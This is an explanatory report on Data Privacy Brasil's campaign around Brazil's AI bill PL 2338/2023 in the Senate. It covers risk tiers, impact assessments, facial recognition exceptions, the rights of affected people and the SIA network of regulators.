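# Data Privacy Brasil's advocacy on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) in the Senate

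## The association, the bill and the Senate committee

Data Privacy Brasil is a Brazilian digital rights organisation that trains data protection professionals, publishes research and lobbies lawmakers. In 2023 and 2024 it campaigned in the Federal Senate for PL 2338/2023, a bill that would give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence. The association wanted stricter duties for riskier AI systems, rights that affected people could enforce, public impact assessments for the riskier uses, and an authority with real supervisory powers. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. The approved version kept the risk levels and a list of rights, but senators had removed several protections, including rules on mass layoffs. In March 2025 the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

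### A school and a research association

Data Privacy Brasil began as a training school in 2018, the year Congress passed the general data protection law (Law 13,709, known as the LGPD), according to the organisation's report on its work in 2022 and 2023 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2024). The school taught professionals the new rules, and its best-known course runs for 58 hours and has had 1,500 students. The non-profit Associação Data Privacy Brasil de Pesquisa followed at the end of 2019, with grants from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Access Now. Luminate, the National Endowment for Democracy and the Brazilian Instituto Clima e Sociedade supported later work.

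In 2023 the school and the research association began to integrate and adopted a single mission and a joint plan running to 2026. Data Privacy Brasil's current website dates the integration itself to 2026, so the two probably aligned their strategies before combining their structures.

Three directors led the organisation during the Senate campaign. Bruno Bioni, a co-founder, is a lawyer who has a doctorate from the University of São Paulo and wrote a book on consent in data protection. Rafael Zanatta had run the digital rights programme at Idec, a consumer protection institute. Mariana Rielli joined from the free-expression group Artigo 19 in 2019 and became co-executive director in July 2023.

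Data Privacy Brasil both sells courses and does grant-funded advocacy, so it has more than one stake in new legislation. The LGPD created a market for its courses, and a general AI law could plausibly create another. It also has ties to the national data protection authority, the ANPD, which the Senate's final text would put in charge of coordinating AI oversight. The organisation has trained ANPD staff, and Bioni represents civil society on the National Data Protection Council, the ANPD's advisory body. The organisation therefore had its own interests in the bill, as did the industry groups on the other side. None of this shows that money drove its positions, many of which went beyond what a training business would need.

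The association also works through Coalizão Direitos na Rede ("the Coalition"), a network of Brazilian digital rights groups, and some people have worked with both. Paula Guedes, who researched AI regulation for the association in 2023, spoke to senators in July 2024 on behalf of the Coalition's AI working group.

### Bioni and the Commission of Jurists

PL 2338/2023 grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier bill, PL 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021. The earlier bill was a short text of principles that left industry largely to regulate itself. Academics and civil society groups, including the association, objected to its content and to how quickly it was passed. When it reached the Senate, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco asked a group of legal experts to write a replacement for it and for two Senate bills on the same subject.

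This Commission of Jurists was created on 17 February 2022. It held four days of public hearings in April and May and a two-day international seminar in June, approved its final report on 1 December and delivered it to Pacheco five days later (Senado Federal, 2022). It had originally been given four months. The jurists heard more than 90 people and received 102 written contributions. According to IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, they also had the Senate's legislative consultants study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. Their report was over 900 pages long and included a draft law of 45 articles.

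Bioni is one of 18 full members listed in the agenda of the first meeting, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 1ª Reunião* (2022). The president was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. In Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva named the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur, the member responsible for compiling the draft, and Bioni as an ordinary member. The agenda lists members without their employers, so the seat was Bioni's and not formally the association's.

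The association has described its role more generously. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that Data Privacy Brasil "participated in drafting the text" through Bioni's contributions. The association's report on 2022 and 2023 lists the nomination among the main impacts of its AI project. One seat in eighteen supports a claim to have contributed to the text but not to have authored it, and the association does not claim authorship.

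Bioni returned to the Senate on 17 October 2023, when the committee then examining the bill held a hearing on the jurists' report. This time the Senate listed him as founding director of Data Privacy Brasil. All five speakers that day had sat on the Commission, so senators heard about the draft only from people who had helped to write it. Critics spoke at later hearings, but Bioni's double role still gave the association an advantage, because it could explain the draft with a drafter's knowledge while campaigning for it.

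### The public note and the comparative study

Pacheco turned the jurists' draft into PL 2338 on 3 May 2023. The association answered with a public note by two of its directors. Zanatta and Bioni (2023), in *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*, welcomed "strong legislation focused on rights". They praised four things in particular:

- stricter controls for high-risk uses of AI;
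- civil liability where systems could produce high or excessive risks;
- definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, which they linked to the Inter-American Convention Against Racism;
- protection for the weaker party, in the tradition of the 1990 Consumer Protection Code.

Bioni, identified in the note as both a director and a member of the Commission, rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, calling it a false trade-off. In the note, the association asked only for adequate discussion with Brazilian society and for Congress to put fundamental rights first, given the country's inequalities. It proposed no amendment. At this stage it was defending a text it liked, and it made detailed demands later, mostly in response to changes to that text.

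*Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), a longer study from the same year, provided the technical backing. It examined how Brazilian bills dealt with three issues that any AI law has to settle: regulation by level of risk, algorithmic impact assessments (documented analyses of what a system does to people's rights) and generative AI. It also aimed to establish how far the Brazilian proposals agreed with rules elsewhere, without treating foreign law as a model to copy.

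They made a qualitative comparison, much of it in tables, between Brazilian texts and about twenty foreign and international sources. The Brazilian texts were five AI bills, the LGPD and a draft data protection law for policing and criminal prosecution. The other sources included the European Union's proposed AI Act, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a Chilean bill, New York City's law on bias audits in hiring, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, China's interim measures on generative AI, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

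Bioni and his two colleagues acknowledged as a limit that, apart from Chile's bill and Brazil's own, most of the laws they compared came from the global North or from international bodies. They chose the laws that the Brazilian media covered most, and they called the work a first step. Another limit is that Bioni was assessing a bill he had helped to draft, which the study found closer to the international trend than any Brazilian rival. The three also criticised the bill, for instance for not expressly including collective rights, such as work and the environment, in impact assessments. Readers can check the comparisons against the laws themselves, so the study is more useful for comparing options than for judging the bill.

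Luminate, the campaign group Eko, and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation paid for the project. The association named only the Böll Foundation when it announced the study.

### How the bill moved through the Senate

A Senate bill usually starts in committee. The committee gives it to a rapporteur, a senator who studies other senators' amendments and writes a report recommending what to do with them. The rapporteur can attach a substitute text, a full redraft that replaces the original if the committee adopts it. When the rapporteur accepts further changes, they issue a supplement to the report with a new consolidated text, so a bill can go through half a dozen versions before anyone votes on it.

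Once the committee approves the report, the bill goes to the full Senate, where members may propose amendments again. If the Senate adopts a substitute, a supplementary round of debate follows. Nobody offered amendments to PL 2338 in that round, so the text stood without another vote. The Chamber of Deputies then reviews the bill under article 65 of the Constitution. Deputies can approve it and send it to the president for signature, reject it, or amend it, in which case it returns to the Senate.

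The Senate set up a temporary internal committee on AI (CTIA) on 15 August 2023 at Pacheco's request, according to Gomes's report on the bill. The committee was to examine the jurists' proposals together with any other bills on the subject. It had 120 days to do so but took almost sixteen months.

The official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that the bill reached the committee on 16 August 2023, that Senator Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur a week later, and that ten hearings followed between 17 October and 1 November. Gomes was already familiar with the subject. He had chaired the opening of the Commission of Jurists in March 2022, as Oliveira reported for the association in *Commission of jurists responsible for creating the Artificial Intelligence regulation project*.

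The committee held three more hearings on 1, 2 and 3 July 2024. The first dealt with risk classification, and its speakers included the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the software companies' association ABES and the AI companies' association Abria. Guedes spoke for the Coalition the next day. On 9 July the committee postponed its decision. It held a last hearing, on self-regulation, on 4 September, where the CNI spoke again. The rapporteur did not present another text until the end of November.

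The main drafts were these:

- **3 May 2023:** the original bill. The text that Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, put forward gave six rights to anyone affected by an AI system and listed fourteen high-risk purposes.
- **24 April 2024:** Gomes's preliminary draft, which his office opened to written comments. The official log has a committee meeting on that day but no formal filing of a text.
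- **7 and 18 June 2024:** the first formal substitute, and then a new report in which Gomes accepted sixteen amendments in full and thirteen in part.
- **4 July 2024:** a supplement, with a consolidated text, that took in further amendments after the week's hearings.
- **28 November 2024:** a second supplement, in two versions on the same day. By the account of Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes cut protections for workers here at the CNI's request.
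- **3 December 2024:** a third supplement, after senators had filed nearly fifty more amendments in less than a week.
- **5 December 2024:** the text that the CTIA approved. Gomes had taken out risks to information integrity as a ground for adding new uses to the high-risk list.

The plenary adopted the last of these five days later, with one wording change in article 44. By then senators had filed 198 amendments in committee and 45 in the plenary, though they withdrew some.

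### The consultation of April and May 2024

Between the preliminary draft and the June substitute, Gomes's office asked the public for comments. It gave people two weeks, from 24 April to 8 May 2024, and received more than 2,000 pages. It later extended the deadline to 22 May.

Nobody outside the Senate could read the submissions. On 17 May the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS Rio), a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, asked the CTIA to publish them all at once. Its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) pointed out that the Commission of Jurists had published all 102 of its written contributions, and that the authorities had done the same with comments on the LGPD and on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's framework law for the internet. The institute saw no legal or technical obstacle, since the access to information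 law supported publication, the LGPD did not prohibit it, and the Senate only had to put the files on its website.

The request came from ITS Rio, not Data Privacy Brasil, but it was relevant to every group trying to influence the bill. The committee's mandate was then due to end on 18 July, which left two months to review thousands of pages. Without the submissions, outsiders could see that the text had changed between April and June but not who had asked for the changes.

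## Classifying systems by risk and assessing their impact

Some groups published their own submissions to the consultation. In theirs, business groups and the Coalition took opposing positions on the bill's central mechanism, which sorts AI systems by risk. To see how the mechanism works, suppose a software company (the developer) sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a retail chain (the deployer) uses it to decide whom to interview.

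1. The developer makes a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that finds the system's risk level.
2. The result puts the system in a category. The bill prohibits uses with excessive risk, allows high-risk uses under conditions, and leaves everything else with few duties.
3. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the developer has to do more, such as documenting the system and testing its accuracy. Applicants gain extra rights, including explanation and human review.
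4. The developer also carries out an algorithmic impact assessment before the tool goes on sale.
5. The conclusions of that assessment become public.

### The arguments over risk-based rules

In the association's 2023 study, Bioni and colleagues argued that duties should rise with the risk in a given context, so two companies in the same industry or supply chain might have very different duties. They expected this to help innovation because a company with a harmless product would have few duties. They also wanted the law to give criteria for each risk level, such as the number of people affected and the degree of automation, because labels alone would leave companies uncertain.

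At a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª* (2023), Bioni said that software for filtering CVs affects a person's access to work, while the same technology, sometimes trained in the same way, may only run a website's chatbot. He also answered those who wanted a law containing only principles, arguing that a principle of non-discrimination would be useless without rights to explanation, transparency and impact assessments to put it into practice. Mendes, the jurists' rapporteur, cited Amazon's recruitment system at the same hearing, which had reproduced a preference for men in past hiring.

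Twenty-four business and professional bodies made the opposing case in a letter dated 3 May 2024, Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). They came from more than ten sectors and included ABES, Abria and the startups' association. They accepted that AI can amplify discrimination, but called the preliminary assessment, the high-risk duties and the impact assessment an excessive governance burden. Their main objection was that the bill overlapped with existing rules. The LGPD already has its own impact report and a principle of non-discrimination, and the ANPD can already punish breaches. Consumer law and the rules of the Central Bank and the health regulator Anvisa cover other uses. They added that the April draft had grown from about 40 articles to 70 while many Brazilian industries were still running their first AI trials.

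Business speakers were blunter at the Senate's 1 July hearing on risk. The agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), lists eight guests, most of them from business and none from a digital rights group. Senator Marcos Pontes, who requested and chaired the hearing, preferred a law based on principles.

Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman IA, complained that even a model for telling cats from dogs would need a prior assessment, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *17ª* (2024). He and Marcelo Almeida of ABES both spoke of censorship. Rodrigo Scotti of Abria cited an ITS Rio count of at least 69 obligations in the Brazilian draft, against 39 in the European Union's law. Jefferson Gomes, speaking for the CNI, said Brazil's proposal was by far the most restrictive among 37 countries.

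Some of these claims do not match the drafts. Companies make the preliminary assessment themselves and need no approval to proceed, so "censorship" is the wrong word. High-risk uses remain legal. Jefferson Gomes said the bill would block his research network's industrial projects, but the factory work he described, such as checking car welds, is on neither the 2023 nor the December 2024 high-risk list.

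The objection about overlap is stronger, because a hiring tool processes personal data and could therefore need both an LGPD report and the new assessment. The new assessment is broader because it covers fundamental rights in general, and Zanatta and Rielli noted that companies could prepare the two together. Existing law also offers most of its remedies after the harm has occurred, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her last.

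Neither side gave senators much evidence. The trade bodies did not estimate what an assessment would cost, and Costa-Ribeiro gave no source for his claim that engineers would spend at least 30% of their time explaining their models. Bioni cited no data showing that impact assessments reduce discrimination. He argues persuasively that principles need procedures, but his argument does not establish how demanding those procedures should be.

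### The preliminary assessment

The bill required a preliminary assessment in its May 2023 version but made it optional in the December 2024 version. Article 13 of the original bill, as published by the Senado Federal, required every AI system to be assessed before it reached the market or entered service. A developer who concluded that a system was not high risk had to keep a record of the reasoning. The authority could reclassify the system and penalise a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment.

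Article 12 of the approved text made assessment optional. It says a company "may" assess its system, and that authorities will treat doing so as good practice and can give it priority in conformity checks. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes the full wording. Speakers at the July hearing were still attacking compulsory assessment, so Gomes made the change after the hearing.

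Under the approved text, sectoral authorities, which each regulate a single industry, can require a company to make or hand over a preliminary assessment. The ANPD can also reclassify a system after hearing the company's defence. Both safeguards depend on a regulator noticing the product. The maker of the hiring tool still owes an impact assessment if it skips the preliminary one, because recruitment is high risk whether or not the company has checked. But a company that never checks may not realise it owes an impact assessment, and it leaves no record for a regulator to examine.

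The association did not protest at first. In December 2024, Zanatta and Rielli described the optional assessment as a way to encourage companies to assess themselves, and counted it as part of the structure that senators had preserved. That was generous, since the original text had made the assessment mandatory.

### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The list of prohibitions grew between the two texts, while the high-risk list became shorter and narrower. The original bill banned subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and universal social scoring by public authorities. All three bans remained in some form. The table shows the main changes, using the December list as Zanatta and Rielli give it.

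| Use | May 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | High risk | High risk |
| Credit scoring | High risk | Not named |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | High risk | Prohibited |
| Enabling child sexual abuse material | Not named | Prohibited |
| Autonomous weapons | Not named | Prohibited |
| Biometric identification in general | High risk | High risk only for emotion recognition |
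| Health applications | High risk | High risk for diagnosis and procedures with significant risks |
| Migration and borders | High risk | High risk when assessing whether to admit people |

Two of the new bans are weaker than they look. The ban on autonomous weapons is unqualified, as the Coalition had asked, but the bill exempts systems that the state develops and uses solely for national defence. The ban on predicting crime is hard to reconcile with an entry in the high-risk list that lets administrative authorities use personal profiles to predict violations. A regulator or court would have to decide which uses are banned and which are high-risk but allowed.

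In April 2024 Gomes proposed dropping the bill's list of high-risk systems and having the SIA, the bill's new network of regulators, regulate such systems using a set of criteria. The trade bodies praised these "more dynamic" parameters. The Coalition and its allies wrote to Gomes on 9 May asking him to keep the criteria but restore part of the original list, so that the most serious uses would count as high risk from the day the law passed (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). By the July hearing the draft had both a list, in article 14, and criteria for adding to it. This matches the Coalition's request, but the order of events does not prove that the letter led to the change.

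Regulators could still add high-risk uses under article 15 of the December text. They would have to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, allow public participation and analyse the effects of the new rule. Under the original bill, the authority could also add prohibited uses, and only one of nine criteria, such as large-scale use, had to be met. Costa-Ribeiro feared that regulators could classify a model as high risk merely because it reached many people. That was a fair reading of the 2023 criteria, but a less fair one of the July draft, which already mentioned likelihood and severity. Zanatta and Rielli reported pressure to weaken article 15, "possibly supported by the federal government", but offered no evidence of who was behind it.

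At the July hearing, Ana Bialer, a consultant to the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, accepted regulation by risk as the most modern approach but asked for exceptions like those in the European law. There, a listed use can escape the high-risk category if the system only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already done. Such exceptions would exempt a court that uses AI to summarise case files. They could also exempt a hiring tool whose maker says it only prepares a shortlist for a human recruiter, even though the recruiter may never review the applicants left off the list.

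The December text is somewhat closer to her position. Student selection systems, for instance, count as high risk only when they are a determining factor in the decision. Zanatta and Rielli's list has no such condition for recruitment, so the hiring tool still counts as high risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

### Facial recognition

The association's clearest defeat on prohibitions was over live facial recognition in public places. Zanatta and Rielli write that it opposed the technology throughout 2024, but the final rules were looser than those in the original bill.

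Under the bill's May 2023 text, the police could use continuous remote biometric identification only if Congress first passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the use in an individual criminal case. Even then, they could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to find victims or missing people, or for crimes in progress. This amounted to a moratorium until Congress acted. Gomes's April 2024 draft was worded as a ban, but it dropped the need for a federal law and widened the exceptions.

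The Coalition and its allies asked Gomes to delete every exception. They argued that using cameras to find one suspect requires scanning everyone who walks past, and that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black people, especially Black women. They cited the violent stop of a mother and son in Bahia, and a football fan wrongly escorted through a full stadium in Sergipe, where the authorities later dropped the system. Mendes had told senators in 2023 that one survey found 90% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. That figure doesn't measure the error rate, because it also depends on where police put cameras and whom they search for.

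The December text kept the ban on real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, with four exceptions:

- **Criminal investigations and proceedings:** a judge must give reasoned authorisation beforehand, there must be reasonable evidence that the person took part, no other means of proof may be available, and the offence cannot be a minor one.
- **Searches and emergencies:** police may look for victims of crime and missing people, or respond to a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
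- **Crimes in progress:** the offence must carry a prison sentence of more than two years, and police must notify a judge immediately.
- **Fugitives and court orders:** police may recapture escaped defendants, execute arrest warrants and enforce restrictive measures that a court has ordered.

The last exception is probably the widest in practice, because a city with many outstanding warrants would always have a reason to keep its cameras running. Use must still be proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official has to review the algorithm's match. The original bill required that review before police took any action against the person. The April draft left out that timing requirement, and Zanatta and Rielli do not mention it in their account of the final text.

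The new wording may be stricter for private companies. The 2023 article covered only public security, but the later ban has no such limit, and all its exceptions concern the police or emergencies. The lawyer Patricia Peck told the July hearing that this left shopping centres, schools, banks and stadiums unsure whether they could keep using facial recognition for security.

### Work before market release

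The approved bill does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as long as those involved follow consumer, environmental and data protection law. Universities and startups can therefore experiment without first meeting the bill's requirements.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), dated 3 December, supported Gomes's text of 28 November but warned that industry was trying to exempt several stages of development and prototyping from basic commitments on impact assessment.

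Long before the sale, the hiring tool's developer chooses the training data, decides what counts as a good candidate and runs the first tests. If the developer trains the tool on a decade of biased hiring decisions and assesses its effect on applicants only in the week before launch, it will find a problem that is expensive to fix. If it has also promised a delivery date, it will have a strong reason to describe the risk as tolerable.

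The worst version of this fear does not seem to have come true. Zanatta and Rielli listed the exemption among the provisions kept in the final round of changes and did not object to it. A high-risk system still needs an impact assessment before release. The exemption affects when the developer has to start looking for risks, and careful developers will start early anyway.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

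Article 25 requires the developer or deployer that puts a high-risk system on the market to assess the system's impact, according to that company's role in the supply chain. The maker of a hiring tool clearly has to do an assessment. It is less certain whether a retailer that uses the tool without selling it must do one, although the retailer knows far more about the jobs and the applicants. Each company can ask others in the chain for the information it needs, but trade and industrial secrets limit what they have to share.

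The developer must finish the assessment before release and update it for as long as the system is in use, at least whenever the system changes significantly. Retraining the hiring tool on a new set of CVs could well count as a significant change. If the developer or the retailer later discovers a serious and unexpected risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the sectoral authority and the other companies in the chain.

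The minimum content is short:

- the risks and benefits for fundamental rights;
- the measures taken to reduce the risks;
- how well those measures work.

For the hiring tool, this should mean checking whether it ranks women or Black applicants lower, correcting the cause and testing again. Beyond that minimum, companies choose their own method. In May 2024 the trade bodies complained that the draft law contained many detailed requirements, which would be hard to say of the approved version.

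Only the conclusions of each assessment become public, and companies can withhold trade and industrial secrets, with details to be set by a later regulation. A job applicant might therefore read that the developer found and reduced a gender bias, but not see the test results or how the program weighs each part of a CV. The 2023 study called for at least a publishable version of each assessment, so the association got roughly its minimum on this point. The usefulness of the published conclusions will depend on how much companies can treat as secret.

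The result on public participation was weaker. Bioni and his colleagues had wanted the people a system affects, especially vulnerable groups, to help assess it. The approved text lets regulators decide when public participation is necessary and when a simplified form is enough. Gomes had also removed workers' specific right to take part.

### The changes sought in September 2025

Once the bill was in the Chamber of Deputies, Data Privacy Brasil tried to regain some of what it had lost by sending a special committee of deputies proposed amendments, with a justification for each. It asked them to change "may" back to "must" in article 12, so that every company would again have to make a preliminary assessment. It argued that this would be a saving for business, since a quick check tells a company whether it needs the full impact assessment. That is true for a company in doubt, but it does not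 address Costa-Ribeiro's complaint about products that are obviously harmless. To deal with that, the association proposed letting the ANPD simplify the check in some cases. Its amendments would also remove sectoral authorities' power to waive the check.

For the impact assessment, the association proposed a minimum method with four stages: preparation, identification of risks, mitigation and monitoring. Companies would have to record foreseeable risks, how many people might be harmed, how the system works, the results of tests for discrimination, and any risk that remained. Public participation would be compulsory unless the ANPD, working with the sectoral authorities, allowed an exception.

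The association also wanted one procedure for the whole economy. The approved text lets both the ANPD and the sectoral authorities set criteria for impact assessments and decide how often companies update them. The association argued that if some sectoral authorities issued rules before others, companies in different sectors would be treated unequally, and that an early sectoral rule might have to change once the ANPD issued a general one. It proposed that the ANPD issue its rules first, and that sectoral authorities could then regulate only specific aspects.

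This would give companies some of the legal certainty that the trade bodies had asked for in 2024, but it would also concentrate power in a central authority, which they had opposed. If the ANPD were slow, every sector would have to wait for it, even though the association wanted to avoid delays in enforcement. There are also no criteria for which systems qualify for the simplified procedure in one proposed article instead of the full method in the article before it.

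## Rights of affected people and the authority to enforce them

An impact assessment examines a system as a whole, so a system can pass and still make a wrong decision about one person. The bill provides individual rights for people in that position. The version the Senate approved divides these rights into two tiers and reserves the stronger one for people affected by high-risk systems.

### Two tiers of rights

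Article 5 of the approved text gives rights to every person or group affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk. They have a right to free and easily understood information about their interactions with the system, including the fact that it is automated. Systems used only for cybersecurity and cyberdefence are exempt from this duty to inform. Affected people also have a right to privacy and data protection, mainly as the LGPD already defines it, and a right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination.

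Article 6 gives further rights to people affected by high-risk systems. They can demand an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, contest it and ask for a review, and have a human review the decision.

The May 2023 bill had only one tier. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) reproduced the bill's six rights alongside their own suggestions in an August technical note for the Coalition. The table compares the 2023 wording with the approved text.

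| Right | Who had it in May 2023 | Who has it in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone affected, in advance | Everyone affected |
| Privacy and data protection | Everyone affected | Everyone affected |
| Non-discrimination | Everyone affected | Everyone affected |
| Explanation | Everyone affected | People affected by high-risk systems |
| Contesting a decision | Anyone facing legal effects or a significant impact | People affected by high-risk systems |
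| Human involvement | Everyone affected | People affected by high-risk systems, as a review |

People affected by systems outside the high-risk list lose the most. The 2023 text would have let people contest a decision because of its effect on them, whereas the approved text makes this right depend on the system's category. The December list does not name credit scoring, for instance, so a refused borrower would have to argue that a loan is an essential service, which the list does include. The LGPD would still let the borrower request a review of a fully automated decision, but it does not guarantee that a human will carry it out.

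This change must date from the November 2024 text, although Zanatta and Rielli did not include it among the setbacks they described. On 4 September 2024, Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a US trade association, told the committee that article 6 covered systems that were high risk or produced "relevant legal effects", according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *22ª* (2024). The bill defines such effects as negative legal consequences for fundamental rights and freedoms, so a harmful decision could have triggered the stronger rights even if the system was not on any list. Gomes published no new text between July and 28 November, and Zanatta and Rielli report that the rights chapter did not change after that.

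Article 49 still uses the older phrase, letting the ANPD audit systems that are high risk or produce relevant legal effects. It could therefore investigate a case in which the affected person has no right to an explanation.

The right to information also became narrower. The 2023 bill listed what people should be told before using a system, including its purpose, its consequences for them, who operated it, what part humans played in the decision, which personal data it used and how accurate it was. Article 5 of the approved text omits this list.

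The approved text protects groups as well as individuals and expressly mentions human review, two gains for affected people that the Coalition had asked for in 2023. But the earlier bill also referred to human "determination" and participation in decisions, which suggests that a person would be involved before the outcome, whereas a review happens afterwards and only if the affected person knows enough to ask for one.

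### A refused welfare benefit

Suppose an automated system refuses a woman's application for a welfare benefit. Systems that assess eligibility for public assistance are on the high-risk list, so she has both tiers of rights.

1. The agency tells her that the system is automated.
2. She asks for an explanation. The agency must provide it free of charge, in simple language and within a reasonable time, which depends on how complex the system is and how many companies are involved. She learns that the system counted her former husband's wages as part of her household income.
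3. She contests the refusal and sends proof that he has moved out.
4. An official reviews the case and corrects the decision.

The rights work well here because the error is a single wrong fact. Her position would be much weaker if the system had refused her because a fraud model gave her a high score. Article 6 requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information but also protects trade and industrial secrets, and leaves the details to a later regulation. The supplier could object to revealing how the model weighs each piece of data. If the agency told her only that her application resembled earlier cases of fraud, she would have nothing specific to rebut.

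The second limit is the "state of the art" clause, under which the rights in article 6 apply in light of the current state of technological development. Whoever is responsible for the system must still always take effective and proportionate measures. In the 2023 list of rights, this qualification applied only to human involvement, but it now also covers explanation and contestation.

The clause makes some sense for explanations, because engineers cannot always trace why a complex model produced a particular score. It makes much less sense for human review, because an official can read an application and check the documents however advanced or opaque the model is. A staff shortage is more likely to be the obstacle, and an agency should not be able to present that as a technical limit. Article 6 also sets no deadline for the review, which could matter a great deal to someone with no income.

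### The dispute over explanation

Lang asked senators to delete articles 5 and 6 and instead put proportionate duties on developers of high-risk systems in article 18. She argued that risk usually appears when someone puts a system to use, and that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour some of the rights. A company cannot easily test for racial bias, for example, without some data on race. But her proposal would take away the affected person's own claim, so a refused applicant would depend on a regulator noticing that the developer had breached its duties.

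At the same hearing, Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer and visiting professor at the law school Faculdade de Direito de Vitória, objected to the term "explainability", which appeared three times in the draft without a definition. Technical teams had told him that if they could explain everything a system did, they would have written ordinary code instead of using AI. He preferred specific transparency requirements that a regulator could check.

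Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, had raised a related problem on 2 July, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *18ª* (2024). He said that an explanation that satisfies one person may mean nothing to another, and that some systems change every day. He also pointed out that the draft protected intellectual property wherever it mentioned explainability, without making clear what counted as intellectual property.

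The Coalition had answered part of this a year earlier. Azevedo and colleagues argued that talk of "black boxes" often gives developers an excuse to keep commercial secrets. An auditor can examine the training data or test the results for discrimination without knowing how the model reached each result. This is a good argument for audits, but it helps the refused applicant less, because she needs to know why she was refused. Prado's specific requirements might help her more than a broad right to explanation, provided they included the main reasons for the decision and the data behind it.

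The Coalition's other requests in 2023 went further than the approved text. It wanted people to receive a short account of the risks they faced, and it wanted the right to information to cover those who never chose to use a system, such as people scored by a bank or scanned by a camera. It also warned against companies giving people more information than they could read.

By July 2024 the Coalition was defending the draft more than trying to extend it. Paula Guedes, its speaker on 2 July, praised the basic rights in the text of 18 June. She argued that most companies would have few duties, citing a European Commission study which estimated that only 5 to 15% of AI systems would count as high risk under the EU's law. The November text limited the second tier of rights to high-risk systems. If Brazil's proportions were similar, most systems would therefore fall outside that tier. Many of them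 would be harmless, but a list of high-risk systems drawn up in advance is bound to miss some harmful ones.

### Objecting to the use of data for training

In September 2025 the association asked deputies to add the right to object to the use of one's personal data in building datasets and training AI systems. The Senate's text did not include this right. It would belong to the first tier, so it would apply whatever the risk level.

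Data Privacy Brasil gave the example of X, LinkedIn and Meta, which had decided to automatically use their users' data to train AI. Such companies rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the LGPD that allows some processing without consent, and announce the new use through changes to their terms and privacy policies. Under the ANPD's guidance, the right to object is essential in these cases, but the association argued that the authority had not been able to deal with so many companies doing this.

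The LGPD already gives people a right to object to data processing done without their consent, but only where the company has broken the law. A user who does not want her old posts in a training set would first have to show that the company had no right to use them. The association's proposal would remove that burden. The Senate had also given copyright holders a way to refuse the use of their works, which makes it hard to justify giving people less control over their personal data.

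The proposal is only one line long, however, and does not settle the hardest questions: whether a developer must retrain a model already trained on the data, and how people can object if they have no account with the company but appear in someone else's photographs. Regulations would have to resolve both before the right could work in practice.

The association proposed two more rights at the same time. One was a right not to suffer abusive manipulation by AI systems, aimed partly at chatbots that flatter users or imitate a human relationship. The other would let people affected by high-risk systems take part in preliminary and impact assessments, either directly or through organisations that represent them. Representation might help welfare claimants, few of whom could spend weeks studying an assessment on their own.

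### From one authority to a network

Article 32 of the 2023 bill left it to the federal executive to designate a competent authority, which would write rules, inspect companies and public bodies, and impose penalties. The authority would also coordinate with the regulators of particular industries, so even the first version did not give all oversight to one body.

Azevedo and colleagues welcomed a central authority because it would interpret the law consistently. They asked for it to have financial, administrative and decision-making autonomy, so that the government could not remove its directors at will and ministries could not overturn its decisions. They wanted this independence because the authority would have to supervise other parts of the state. In the case of the refused benefit, for example, it would be investigating a government agency.

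The ANPD wanted the enforcement role. It had a plausible case, since systems that assess people nearly always process personal data, and it already supervised that processing. The Coalition was willing to accept the ANPD in the role if the agency received wider powers, more money and more qualified staff.

The bill had moved from a centralised authority to a network of regulators by April 2024, earlier than the June and July dates in the association's account by Zanatta and Rielli. Gomes's April draft already contained the network, called the SIA, and in May the ANPD described that draft as a hybrid system. By 18 June the text named the ANPD as coordinator, and Guedes praised the arrangement at the July hearing.

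Under the approved text the SIA has four parts:

- The ANPD coordinates the system, issues general binding rules on matters such as impact assessments and serious incidents, and represents Brazil in international AI bodies.
- Sectoral authorities such as Anatel, Anvisa and the Central Bank write specific rules for their industries, inspect companies and impose penalties.
- The Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (CRIA) produces guidelines and gives regulators and civil society a forum for working together.
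- The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA) provides technical and scientific guidance.

Anvisa would therefore be the main regulator of a hospital's diagnostic software and would apply the ANPD's general rules. The ANPD has full powers over economic activities without their own regulator, which would probably include recruitment software.

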